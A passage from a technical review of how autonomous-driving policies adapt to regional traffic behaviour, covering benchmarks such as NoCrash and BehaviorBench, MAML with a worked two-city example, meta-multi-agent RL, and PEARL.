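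Traffic density also complicates comparisons of lane changing. In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured the share of recorded trajectories that include a lane change. Driving models that they adapted to Chinese and American motorway data gave shares of 0.32 and 0.29, close to the recordings. The difference is small, and the measure also depends on how long a stretch of road the cameras covered. The German cars in their data mostly drove at 15 to 45 m/s and the Chinese and American ones at 0 to 25 m/s, so the German traffic was probably much lighter. They also classified drivers as conservative, moderate or aggressive by speed and acceleration. The "conservative" Chinese drivers averaged 2.3 m/s, about 8 km/h, on a motorway. They were surely in a jam, so the figure doesn't show how they would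 drive on a clear road.

Gap acceptance, the choice of which gaps to take, is harder to compare across countries. *Key Variables of Merging Behaviour* describes the usual theory, in which each driver has a smallest acceptable gap that depends partly on how much of the acceleration lane is left. *Empirical study of lane-changing behavior on three Chinese freeways* shows how much accepted gaps can vary within one country. On the fastest and smoothest of the three roads, the new follower's median headway fell from 2.81 s to 1.17 s after a lane change. The drop was smaller on the slower roads. A policy that always left the new follower at least the 1.8 s that German authorities recommend would have rejected most of the lane changes that drivers made on the fastest road.

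Evidence on yielding is mostly anecdotal. Drawing on published studies, blogs and expert opinion, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* that Chinese drivers on a main road commonly slow down to let a car in from the side even when they have priority, whereas North American drivers seldom do. They also cite research in which people in Britain expected a car on a slip road to accelerate, while people in Germany preferred it to slow down. If that holds on real roads, a merging car that speeds up would make its intention clear to a British driver but might surprise a German one. The claim about Chinese courtesy seems hard to reconcile with the short following distances in the Chinese recordings, and nobody seems to have measured how often drivers in each country yield at the same density.

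Drivers in the same city also differ a great deal. In 2018, Zhu and colleagues found such large differences among 42 Shanghai drivers that they recommended simulating several types of driver instead of one average driver. Even with a city's exact average headway, a policy would still have to predict how the particular driver behind a gap will behave.

### More traffic on the same streets

In a simulator, researchers can change the traffic while keeping the road the same. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced NoCrash, an early and influential test of this kind in the CARLA simulator. It uses the same 25 routes at three traffic levels: empty, regular and dense. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time without a collision above a set strength. Running a red light doesn't count as a failure unless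 it causes a crash. *Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Driving with Multi-View Attention Learning* (2023) describes a version with 15 vehicles and 50 pedestrians in regular traffic, and 70 vehicles and 150 pedestrians in dense traffic.

Codevilla and colleagues' best policy, CILRS, learned by behaviour cloning from camera images. Its success rates were:

| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
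|---|---|---|
| Empty | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

On empty streets, the new town and weather lowered the success rate by only 7 points, while adding dense traffic to the familiar town lowered it by 55. Each change also made the other more harmful. Moving to the new town eliminated about a fourteenth of the successes on empty streets but a third in regular traffic.

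More data of the same kind didn't help. Policies trained on 10 hours of driving mostly did better than those trained on 100, especially in dense traffic. One reason was what Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem. In the recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the policy learns to treat being stationary as a reason not to move. The random seed used in training also mattered. Of two policies that differed only in their seed, one often hit other cars in dense traffic and the other stopped so much that it ran out of time.

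*Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) reports an RL policy that takes a compact description of the scene as input and succeeded on 95% of dense drives in the training town and 91% in the new one. The 2019 imitation policies' difficulty with dense traffic therefore came from the policies rather than the traffic itself. *Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Driving with Multi-View Attention Learning* later reported that the dense setting's default density always ends in deadlock at junctions, and *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) added a "busy" level between regular and dense to avoid this. Such deadlock is hard to reconcile with a 95% success rate unless the traffic behaved differently in different versions of the simulator. The dense setting is still in use, for instance in *PlanRL* (2026).

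NoCrash varies the number of road users but not how they drive, so it can't show whether a policy that copes with 70 polite drivers would also cope with 70 impatient ones.

### Different drivers on the same streets

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) used BehaviorBench to test the same planners among eight kinds of simulated traffic. Each drive starts from positions in Waymo's recordings of American traffic and lasts about nine seconds. One set of 1,000 scenarios is a random sample, and another contains the 1,000 most interactive ones, chosen for features such as crossing paths, near-collisions and many nearby cars. The planners receive a list of nearby road users and road segments instead of camera images.

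The kinds of traffic are:

- IDM cars with a desired headway of 1.5 s.
- PPO cars, which share a policy trained by self-play, meaning that copies of it controlled all the vehicles during training. It got reward only for reaching its goal and penalties for collisions and leaving the road.
- SMART cars, driven by a network that learned from Waymo's recordings to predict everyone's next half-second of movement.
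- Replayed cars, which repeat their recorded paths.
- Aggressive, normal and cautious cars, and a mixture of the three. All come from a second self-play policy that receives the weights of its own reward as an input. The aggressive setting has a small collision penalty, while the cautious one earns the goal reward only by arriving at under 5 m/s.

Each drive gets a score of

$$(1-C)(1-R)\,G\,\big(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{lane}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centre}}\big),$$

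where $C$ is 1 if the planner caused a collision, $R$ is 1 if it left the road and $G$ is 1 if it reached the goal. Any of the three failures makes the whole score zero. The remaining terms, each between 0 and 1, reward gentle driving, pointing along the lane and staying near its centre. The benchmark counts hitting a car in front as the planner's fault, but not being hit from behind while keeping to its lane.

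These are the average scores, multiplied by 100, on the interactive scenarios. The IDM planner uses the formula above to follow its lane, and PDM is the rule-based planner that also appeared in *Shift & Drift*.

| Traffic | IDM planner | PDM | SMART | PPO | PDM+PPO hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.52 | 29.06 | 33.29 | 59.53 | 59.37 |
| Aggressive | 19.62 | 33.98 | 34.86 | 58.44 | 63.97 |
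| Normal | 19.24 | 29.55 | 33.20 | 54.05 | 61.07 |
| Mixed | 16.37 | 24.55 | 29.51 | 51.46 | 56.71 |
| SMART | 15.70 | 30.43 | 36.20 | 48.50 | 54.09 |
| IDM | 15.05 | 23.99 | 27.72 | 46.69 | 48.49 |
| Cautious | 12.44 | 16.54 | 21.49 | 44.34 | 47.60 |
| Replayed | 12.13 | 20.60 | 37.65 | 38.81 | 41.66 |

The PPO planner beats the other three basic planners in every kind of traffic here because it pushes through. On the random scenarios, where there is less to negotiate, PDM beats it every time. Among PPO cars, the PPO planner scores 59.53 despite a success rate of almost 97%. It loses most of the missing points for jerky driving that wanders within the lane, which its simple reward did not discourage.

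### Overfitting or harder traffic?

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that policies trained purely by self-play overfit to their training opponents, but the PPO planner transfers rather well compared with three planners that never trained against PPO cars. Its score falls from 59.53 among copies of itself to 46.69 among IDM cars and 44.34 among cautious ones, losses of 22% and 26%. The other three, the IDM planner, PDM and SMART, lose 17% to 27% when moved from PPO to IDM traffic and 35% to 43% when moved to cautious traffic, so the PPO planner's drop is weak evidence of overfitting.

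Slow traffic is harder to get through in nine seconds. PDM reaches its goal in 31% of drives among PPO cars and 17% among cautious ones, with almost no change in collisions. The simulator removes each car once it arrives, so faster drivers probably leave more room for the others.

The collision rates are stronger evidence of overfitting. The PPO planner causes a collision in 0.5% of interactive drives among PPO cars, 4.0% among IDM cars and 5.9% among cautious cars. PDM's rates in the same three kinds of traffic are 0.9%, 1.7% and 1.0%. PDM has fewer chances to hit anything because it moves much less. But the hybrid planner reaches two-thirds of its goals in IDM traffic and causes collisions in only 0.5% of drives, so most of the PPO planner's collisions in that traffic must have been avoidable.

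Training longer didn't eliminate collisions with IDM cars. Over 100 billion steps of experience, the PPO policy's collision rate against its own copies stayed near zero, while its rate against IDM cars stayed roughly ten times higher and showed no steady improvement. The gap between the two rates was even wider for a version trained with a more detailed reward. If the policy had been learning to handle drivers in general, its collision rate against IDM cars should have fallen at least somewhat with practice.

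SMART learned from human recordings instead of self-play, but it shows the same pattern. Its collision rate rises from 3.5% among PPO cars to 14.3% among IDM cars and 15.3% among cautious ones. It is also the only planner that does best among replayed cars, whose movements come from the same kind of recordings it trained on. Both learned planners seem to have adapted to how other cars drove in training, and both collide more often when a car ahead is slower or more hesitant than those cars were. The PPO planner's 21.2% collision rate in replayed traffic has a different cause, because replayed cars will drive straight through a vehicle that wasn't in the original recording.

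Traffic can be familiar to a policy without being identical to its training traffic. The PPO planner never trained with aggressive cars, but it does almost as well among them as among its own copies, with a collision rate of 0.9%. Both drive fast and assertively. The failures come when traffic gets more timid, although one might expect more trouble from moving a policy to a city of pushy drivers. When Distelzweig and colleagues let the cautious policy drive among IDM cars, it collided slightly more often than the normal one. They attribute this to hesitation in dense traffic.

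None of these styles represents a real city. On the realism measure from the Waymo challenge, recorded human driving scores 0.80 on the interactive scenarios and SMART scores 0.74. The IDM scores 0.67, the three driving styles 0.65 to 0.68, and the PPO cars 0.64. The results are therefore strong evidence that a policy can fail among unfamiliar drivers, but the size of the loss is a poor estimate of what it would be in Boston or Singapore.

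### Combining rules with a learned policy

The hybrid planner uses PDM for routine driving and the PPO policy when PDM can't find an acceptable action. At each step, PDM predicts that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction for four seconds. It then proposes 15 ways of following the lane at different target speeds and scores each for safety, progress and comfort. If any proposal scores above zero, the car follows the best one. If all of them score zero, because each would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the PPO policy takes over. The planner simulates that policy's eight most probable actions for one second each and picks the one with the best score.

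This planner comes first in every row of the table except PPO traffic, where it is 0.16 points behind. Its advantage over PPO alone comes partly from smoother driving, which the benchmark rewards, and partly from fewer collisions in most kinds of traffic. The improvement nearly disappears on older tests, such as nuPlan's standard scenarios, where the planner scored 92.49 and PDM alone scored 92.13. However, the researchers had to skip the one-second trials there because the simulator is slower. Those scenarios leave little room for improvement because lane following with a collision check already solves most of them.

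In every city, the hybrid checks its options against simulated cars that never react to it, and it doesn't learn how local drivers behave. On the interactive scenarios, its scores declined once these trials ran longer than a second, although looking further ahead ought to help a planner. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute the decline to the fixed predictions. The further ahead the planner looks, the more it relies on the assumption that other drivers won't make room, and the more cautious its choices become.

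## Meta-learning a starting policy that adapts in a few updates

A policy can learn how local drivers behave through fine-tuning, which is further training on driving in the target environment. With reinforcement learning, fine-tuning can take a great many drives, and the policy drives badly during the first of them. Meta-learning tries to find starting parameters from which the policy can adapt in fewer drives.

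Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) proposed the best-known method, MAML, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. "Model-agnostic" means it works with any model trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

### The inner and outer loops

MAML trains on many tasks, or driving environments. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss of a policy with parameters $\theta$ in task $i$. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the loss is the expected return with a minus sign. The inner loop makes a copy of the parameters for each task and improves the copy with a gradient step of size $\alpha$:

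$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta).$$

The outer loop tests each adapted copy on new data from its task. It then changes the original parameters, with step size $\beta$, so that the next round's copies will do better:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i').$$

MAML minimises $\sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$, the loss after adaptation, whereas ordinary joint pretraining minimises $\sum_i L_i(\theta)$, the loss before it. After training, engineers keep $\theta$ and run only the inner loop in the new city.

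The outer loop has to work out how a change in $\theta$ affects the result of the inner step. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_i') = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_i(\theta)\big)\, \nabla L_i(\theta_i'),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2 L_i$ contains the second derivatives of the loss. These are expensive to compute for a large network. The first-order approximation leaves them out and uses $\nabla L_i(\theta_i')$ alone. When Finn and colleagues tried this on an image-recognition test with five examples per class, accuracy was 63.15%, against 63.11% for the full method, and the network computation ran about a third faster.

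For a driving policy, both loops need driving data. The policy first drives several times in task $i$ with parameters $\theta$ to provide data for the inner gradient, then several more times with $\theta_i'$ for the outer gradient. Each additional inner step needs a new batch of drives, because the policy-gradient formula holds only for actions chosen by the current policy. In the 2017 experiments with simulated running robots, each inner step used 20 or 40 runs of 200 time steps, and two or three inner steps were enough for good performance.

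Joint pretraining can fail badly when tasks contradict one another. Finn and colleagues trained networks on many sine waves of different heights and phases, then tested whether they could fit a new wave from five points. The correct output for the same input differed from wave to wave, so joint pretraining gave the network no useful starting point, and it couldn't fit the new wave. The network trained with MAML could, and it also got the half of the curve that contained no points roughly right. The same difficulty arises in driving when the correct action in the same situation differs between cities.

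### A worked example with two cities

Suppose that a policy has a single parameter $\theta$, which sets how assertively it merges. The best setting is 0 in city A and 1 in city B, and mistakes cost four times as much in city B:

$$L_A(\theta) = \tfrac12\theta^2, \qquad L_B(\theta) = \tfrac12 \cdot 4\,(\theta-1)^2.$$

Joint pretraining minimises the sum of the two cities' losses. Setting its derivative $\theta + 4(\theta - 1)$ to zero gives $\theta = 0.8$, which is close to $\theta = 1$, the best setting for the city where errors raise the loss more.

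For MAML, take an inner step of $\alpha = 0.2$. In city A, the step multiplies the distance to the best setting by $1 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.8$. In city B, it multiplies the distance by $1 - 0.2 \times 4 = 0.2$, because a steeper loss has a larger gradient. The total loss after one step is therefore

$$\tfrac12(0.8\,\theta)^2 + 2\,\big(0.2\,(\theta-1)\big)^2 = 0.32\,\theta^2 + 0.08\,(\theta-1)^2,$$

and its minimum is at $\theta = 0.2$. MAML starts close to city A's setting because one update corrects most of the error in city B anyway. The first-order approximation ends up halfway between the cities, at 0.5.

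| Starting policy | City A before | City B before | Total before | City A after one step | City B after one step | Total after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pretraining, $\theta = 0.8$ | 0.320 | 0.080 | 0.400 | 0.205 | 0.003 | 0.208 |
| First-order MAML, $\theta = 0.5$ | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| MAML, $\theta = 0.2$ | 0.020 | 1.280 | 1.300 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 0.064 |

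In this example, MAML has more than three times the total loss of joint pretraining at the start and less than a third of it after one update. The starting loss matters because the car has to make its first drives in the new city with the starting policy. In city B, where mistakes are most serious, MAML's loss is 16 times that of joint pretraining before the update and still higher after it. The standard MAML objective doesn't prevent this because it doesn't count how the car performs while collecting data.

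The advantage also fades with further training. After ten steps, the total loss is about 0.004 from the joint start and 0.0002 from the MAML start, both negligible. The results depend on the inner step size $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.25$, a single update would reach the best setting in city B from anywhere, so MAML would start exactly at city A's setting. With $\alpha$ above 0.5, an update in city B would overshoot so far that it increased the loss there.

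### Lane changes in heavier traffic

*Meta Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Change Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is an early application of MAML to changes in traffic. The car drives on an 800-metre stretch of a real three-lane motorway, modelled in the traffic simulator SUMO, and must change lanes before its exit. The policy decides which car ahead to follow and whether to keep its lane, change lanes or abort a lane change.

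Each task was a level of traffic density, set by the probability that SUMO released another car in a given second. The training tasks used probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the test used 0.7. That is an average of 2,520 cars an hour, compared with at most 1,800 in training. The inner loop used PPO, and a safety module replaced any action it classified as leading to a collision.

The comparison agent had the same network and trained on a mixture of the same three densities. Both agents then adapted to the heavy traffic:

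| Gradient steps in heavy traffic | Success, pretrained | Success, MAML | Collisions, pretrained | Collisions, MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 98% | 20% | 2% |
| 20 | 86% | 100% | 14% | 0% |
| 40 | 90% | 100% | 8% | 0% |

Success and collision rates add up to almost 100% everywhere, so nearly every failure was a crash and not a missed exit. The MAML agent scored slightly lower on efficiency, which Ye and colleagues say is because it learned to wait for a safe opening. The two agents had similar collision rates before adapting, so MAML didn't start out worse, as it did in the two-city example.

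Each update needs fresh driving in the new traffic, here 512 simulator steps, so five updates take 2,560 steps and 40 take 20,480. If a step lasted a tenth of a second, five updates would take about four minutes of driving and 40 would take about 34. This is very little data by the standards of reinforcement learning, but on a real road the car would have to collect it in heavy traffic with a policy that hadn't yet adapted. Even after five updates, the collision rate is 2%, or one crash in every 50 lane changes.

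Ye and colleagues name road geometry and regional driving habits among the changes their method could handle, but their experiment varies only density. The other cars follow the IDM in both training and testing, so the car never meets drivers who follow other vehicles differently. MAML also assumes that a new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. The result at a release probability of 0.7, which is outside the training range, counts in the method's favour, but the road and the drivers stayed the same. *Meta-MSCC* (2025) addresses road layout. It uses a form of meta-reinforcement learning to control connected automated vehicles on weaving segments, the stretches of motorway where entering and leaving traffic cross, and is intended to produce a model that transfers between such segments.

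### When the other drivers adapt too

Other drivers react to the car, so the traffic may change while the policy is adapting to it. In *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*, Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026) treat this as a game in which every vehicle has its own policy and reward. The policies are in a Nash equilibrium when no vehicle can get a higher return by changing only its own policy.

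They extend the idea to starting policies. Let $\theta_i$ be vehicle $i$'s starting parameters and $\theta_{-i}$ those of all the others. Let $U_m(\theta)$ be everyone's parameters after adapting to task $m$, and $J_{i,m}$ the return that vehicle $i$ then gets. Its expected return after adaptation is

$$\Psi_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[J_{i,m}(U_m(\theta))\big].$$

A set of starting policies $\theta^*$ is a meta-Nash equilibrium if, for every vehicle $i$ and every alternative start $\tilde\theta_i$,

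$$\Psi_i(\theta_i^*, \theta_{-i}^*) \ge \Psi_i(\tilde\theta_i, \theta_{-i}^*).$$

In other words, no vehicle would do better after adaptation if it alone had started from a different policy.

Finding such a point is hard in general, because when several vehicles learn at once, one vehicle's improvement can undo another's, and the process may never settle. Yan and colleagues avoid this by using potential games. In a potential game there is a single function $\Phi$, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a vehicle's own return whenever that vehicle alone changes its policy. If every vehicle follows the gradient of its own return, the vehicles together follow the gradient of $\Phi$. The problem then has the same form as ordinary MAML, with one quantity to maximise:

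$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_m\big[\Phi_m\big(\theta + \eta\,\nabla\Phi_m(\theta)\big)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the inner step size.

A potential exists only if the rewards have a particular structure. In this study, each vehicle loses reward for departing from 15 m/s and for accelerating or braking hard, and these terms depend only on its own driving. It also loses reward for getting too close to another vehicle in its lane, or for reaching the merging point at nearly the same time as a vehicle from the other lane. The two vehicles share these last penalties equally. On a real slip road, the driver with priority may care much less about a near miss than the driver trying to merge.

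In the experiment, one vehicle merges from a slip road into a lane with eight others, four ahead of it and four behind. Steering follows a fixed path, so each vehicle chooses only its acceleration, twice a second. A task is a set of eight weights that determine how much priority each surrounding vehicle gives to keeping its speed. A large weight makes a vehicle aggressive, because keeping its distance then has relatively less priority. Meta-training ran for 1,500 rounds of 16 tasks, with one inner step per task and the first-order approximation.

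After about ten gradient steps, the policies performed as well as ones trained fully on the test task. With two aggressive vehicles behind it, the merging car slowed down, let both pass and joined the lane in front of the third. With three aggressive vehicles, it let three pass, and with four it merged behind all of them.

Yan and colleagues then tested 50 random tasks with 100 starting situations each, and compared MAML with a policy pretrained on one other task:

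| Measure | Fully trained on the test task | MAML, adapted | Pretrained, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 5,000 runs | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Average minimum distance to another vehicle | 14.95 m | 14.98 m | 13.18 m |
| Average speed | 11.77 m/s | 12.20 m/s | 11.49 m/s |
| Average acceleration or braking | 0.459 m/s² | 0.591 m/s² | 0.642 m/s² |
| Average jerk | 0.245 m/s³ | 0.642 m/s³ | 0.117 m/s³ |

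The collision result is weak evidence of safety because zero collisions in 5,000 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.06%, and these runs are not fully independent because they share 50 sets of drivers. The baseline is also easier to beat than the one in the lane-change study because it was trained on a single mixture of drivers. The MAML policy was trained on thousands of mixtures, so some of the benefit may come from more varied training.

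MAML's jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as jolting) is more than five times as high as the pretrained policy's. The reward penalises strong acceleration but not jerk, so adding a jerk penalty might fix this. The exact ratio is uncertain because the paper reports 0.6424 for both MAML's jerk and the pretrained policy's acceleration, and one of them may be a misprint.

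The larger problem for a car in a new city is that all nine vehicles adapt together. They share one network, which takes a vehicle's index number as input, so each gradient step changes how all of them drive. On a real road, the other drivers wouldn't update their policies along with the car. The update also needs the gradient of $\Phi_m$, which includes the weights in every driver's reward, so a real car would have to estimate how aggressive the drivers around it are before its first update. For now, the method seems better suited to a simulator, where engineers choose the drivers and want the traffic to settle quickly into a plausible pattern.

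The theory doesn't fully cover the experiment either. Yan and colleagues prove that a point where no vehicle can improve by a small change is a meta-Nash equilibrium, but only if the returns satisfy a condition called gradient domination, which rules out getting stuck at a local optimum. They assume this condition and don't prove that it holds for neural networks. They also prove that the game over starting policies has a potential if each vehicle's adaptation doesn't depend on the others' policies. In the experiment it does depend on them, because every gradient is affected by how all nine vehicles drive. The equilibrium is also defined by whether one vehicle could do better by changing its policy while the others keep theirs, but the vehicles in the experiment share a network, so none of them can freely change its policy alone.

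### Adapting to a driver from recordings

MAML needs no trial driving when the policy learns by imitation, since recordings can supply the data for both loops. In *MetaFollower*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) used MAML to predict how individual people follow the car ahead, treating each of 44 drivers in Shanghai as one task. They meta-trained the model on 33 drivers, then adapted it to each of the other 11 with a third of that driver's recordings and tested it on the rest. Adaptation used roughly 28 recordings per new driver, each longer than 15 seconds, or at least seven minutes in total.

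The model uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the last few moments, to set the parameters of the IDM, such as the desired headway. The IDM formula then gives the acceleration. The parameters, which are fixed in the ordinary IDM, can therefore vary during a drive.

| Model | Squared error in the gap | Collisions per 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| IDM with fixed parameters | 29.26 | 0 |
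| Network, trained only on the new driver | 26.67 | 55.8 |
| Network, pretrained and fine-tuned | 16.86 | 24.6 |
| Network, MAML | 14.66 | 18.1 |
| Network and IDM, pretrained and fine-tuned | 14.06 | 6.6 |
| Network and IDM, MAML | 10.95 | 0 |

In this comparison, ordinary pretraining on other drivers cut the error by 37%. Replacing it with MAML cut the error by a further 13% for the plain network and 22% for the hybrid. Adding the IDM helped about as much as MAML did and prevented more of the simulated collisions. For the hybrid, MAML lowered the typical error in the gap from about 3.7 m to 3.3 m, if the distances are in metres. Collisions fell from four to none in a test set of about 600, which could be luck.

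Chen and colleagues adapted their model to new drivers in the same city, not to a new city, and the model only follows the car ahead. The approach could still help in a new place, for example by adjusting simulated traffic to match a few hours of local recordings. However, a policy that copied the gaps local drivers keep would also copy the unsafe gaps.

### MAML against ordinary pretraining

Fine-tuning after joint pretraining is much simpler than MAML, so MAML is worth using only if it performs clearly better. It did so in the lane-change study and in the 2017 robot experiments, where pretraining was sometimes worse than starting from random parameters. Other comparisons favour pretraining. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared the two approaches on three benchmarks. When the new tasks were more than variations of one task, pretraining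 on many tasks and then fine-tuning did as well as meta-learning or better, with less computation.

One explanation is that MAML's objective is better suited to fast adaptation but harder to optimise. *Modeling and Optimization Trade-off in Meta-learning* (2020) proves for a simple regression problem that, with few samples, the larger optimisation error can cancel the benefit of the better objective. In its reinforcement learning tests, joint training was competitive with MAML and often beat it, especially when there was little experience to train on. In the two-city example, MAML's best start is 0.2, and any start between −0.4 and 0.8 gives a lower loss after one step than the joint start does. Joint training would therefore do better if noisy gradients moved MAML's result more than 0.6 from its best start. In at least one driving experiment, MAML failed to adapt at all.

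The choice between meta-learning and fine-tuning also depends on how much data is available from the target. *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023) trained simulated robots to imitate a policy from 1, 10, 25 or 50 demonstrations, and concluded that fine-tuning may be more practical when more demonstrations are available. Joint pretraining on several environments also had an advantage over meta-learning from the same kind of data. A company entering a new city can usually record far more than 50 drives, which weakens the case for a method designed for very small samples.

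Some of what looks like fast adaptation may come from the starting policy alone. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) tested first-order MAML on a goal-reaching problem with six training goals and three new ones. Before any adaptation, the policy already reached the new goals in 75% of runs, and a policy trained from scratch needed about 2,000 runs to match its return. Adapting with 100 runs did not improve the average return, which was 1.53 before and 1.52 after. One update did raise the success rate to as much as 86%, but only with enough data to estimate the gradient well. Tests of MAML for driving should therefore report performance both before and after adaptation.

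It is also unclear where to get enough tasks. MAML treats each task as a single training example, so the four cities in nuPlan would provide only four. Simulators can generate thousands of tasks by varying density or aggressiveness, as both driving studies that used reinforcement learning did, but these tasks vary only in ways that the researchers thought to include. Whether different cities count as variations of one task depends on how they differ. A denser motorway is probably a variation of the same task, but a switch of driving side is closer to the robot experiments in which some tasks required running forwards and others backwards, so a single policy trained on all of them has to average contradictory actions.

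### Adapting to the vehicle instead of the traffic

Meta-learning works on much shorter timescales when a car adapts to its own motion. The controller in *meta learning enhanced online adaptive control for robust motion* adapted to unfamiliar conditions within 1.8 seconds, and its tests included a real vehicle. It reduced sideways deviation from a planned path by up to 72.6% compared with a baseline, and each control step took about 15 milliseconds to compute. *Meta-Learning Online Dynamics Model Adaptation in Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) adapts a physics-based model of how the vehicle moves off-road, and uses meta-learning to set how quickly the model changes as new data arrive.

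A controller that predicts the car's motion adapts faster than a merging policy that learns from reward because it can compare its prediction with the actual motion many times a second. Each comparison gives it a precise error to learn from, while the merging policy gets only one noisy return from a whole merge. But other drivers' behavior also provides a lot of information from moment to moment, such as the gaps they keep and whether they slow down for someone else. A policy can use these observations without waiting for a reward or changing its parameters.

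## Inferring local traffic behaviour from recent observations

A car can adapt to local drivers without changing its policy's parameters. It estimates a short description of the local traffic from recent observations and gives that description to the policy as an extra input. The policy becomes $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, z)$, where $\theta$ is the fixed parameters and $z$ is the description, called a latent variable because the car can't observe it directly.

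In the merging example, going was the better choice if the driver behind the gap would make room with a probability above 0.6. Suppose 80% of drivers make room in one kind of city and 40% in another, and a newly arrived car considers both kinds equally likely. It then estimates the probability that a driver will make room at exactly 0.6. If it sees a driver close a gap on somebody else, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that it is in the 80% kind of city to 0.25 and the estimate to 0.5, so the car should wait. If that driver makes room instead, the estimate rises to 0.67 and the car should go. A single observation of other drivers can therefore change the car's action without the car having to attempt a merge.

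### How PEARL works

The best-known method of this kind in reinforcement learning is PEARL, which Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*. In a new environment it works as follows:

1. The belief about $z$ starts as a standard normal distribution, the prior, because there is no local data yet.
2. The algorithm draws one value of $z$ from the belief, and the policy drives a whole episode with it.
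3. Each step of the drive becomes a transition $c_n = (s, a, r, s')$, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. All the transitions so far form the context.
4. A neural network called the encoder turns each transition into a normal distribution over $z$, with mean $\mu_n$ and variance $\sigma_n^2$. The product of these distributions is the new belief.
5. The next episode starts again at step 2 with the new belief.

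For a single latent number, the product is a normal distribution with

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_n \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_n \frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}.$$

A transition on an empty road contains little information about other drivers, so a good encoder gives it a large variance, which keeps it from affecting the mean much. The formula ignores the order of the transitions. Rakelly and colleagues justify this for fully observed states, but in traffic the order may matter, for example if a driver hesitates before closing a gap.

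Training covers many tasks and adjusts the encoder and the policy together with a critic, a network that predicts the return an action will lead to. The encoder's loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid c)}\big[L_{\text{critic}}(z)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid c)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big),$$

where $q(z \mid c)$ is the belief. The first term is small if $z$ helps the critic predict returns. The second term penalises beliefs that differ from the prior, which discourages the encoder from storing details that don't affect the return. As the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the policy's parameters change only in this training phase and not while it adapts to a new task.

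Unlike MAML, PEARL can train on old experience stored in a buffer. In tests with simulated walking and running robots, it needed 20 to 100 times less training experience than earlier methods.

Drawing $z$ at random lets a policy explore. In one test, a simulated robot had to find a hidden goal and was rewarded only near it. PEARL sent the robot towards one guessed location per episode, while a version without randomness in $z$ failed. A car using this method on its first drive in a new city would also act on a guess, for example that all drivers there make room.

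### Hostile cars and mixed drivers

In *Quick Learner Automated Vehicle Adapting its Roadmanship to Varying Traffic Cultures*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2021) tested PEARL and MAML on optional lane changes, such as overtaking a slower car, on a simulated motorway. They built two families of environments, both with 10 to 30 vehicles and varying density. In the first, up to three of the vehicles were attackers, trained in an earlier study to provoke collisions that would be mostly the automated car's fault.

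In the second family, the other cars followed the IDM within their lane and the MOBIL rule for changing lanes. Let $a$ be a car's present acceleration and $\tilde a$ its acceleration if the lane change goes ahead. The subscripts stand for the driver who is considering the change ($c$), the car that would be behind in the new lane ($n$) and the car now behind in the old lane ($o$). The driver changes lanes if

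$$(\tilde a_c - a_c) + p\,\big[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)\big] > \Delta a_{\text{th}} \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde a_n > -b_{\text{safe}}.$$

The politeness factor $p$ sets how much the effect on the two followers counts relative to the driver's own gain. At $p = 0$ the driver ignores that effect, but the second condition still prevents lane changes that would force the new follower to brake harder than $b_{\text{safe}}$.

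| Driver type | Politeness $p$ | Threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ | Braking limit $b_{\text{safe}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0 | 0.8 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Normal | 0.3 | 1.0 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Conservative | 0.5 | 1.2 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |

Suppose a lane change would increase the driver's acceleration by 1.1 m/s², reduce the new follower's by 0.6 and increase the old follower's by 0.2, without hard braking. The left side is 1.1 for the aggressive driver, who changes lanes. It is 0.98 for the normal driver and 0.9 for the conservative one, and both stay in their lanes.

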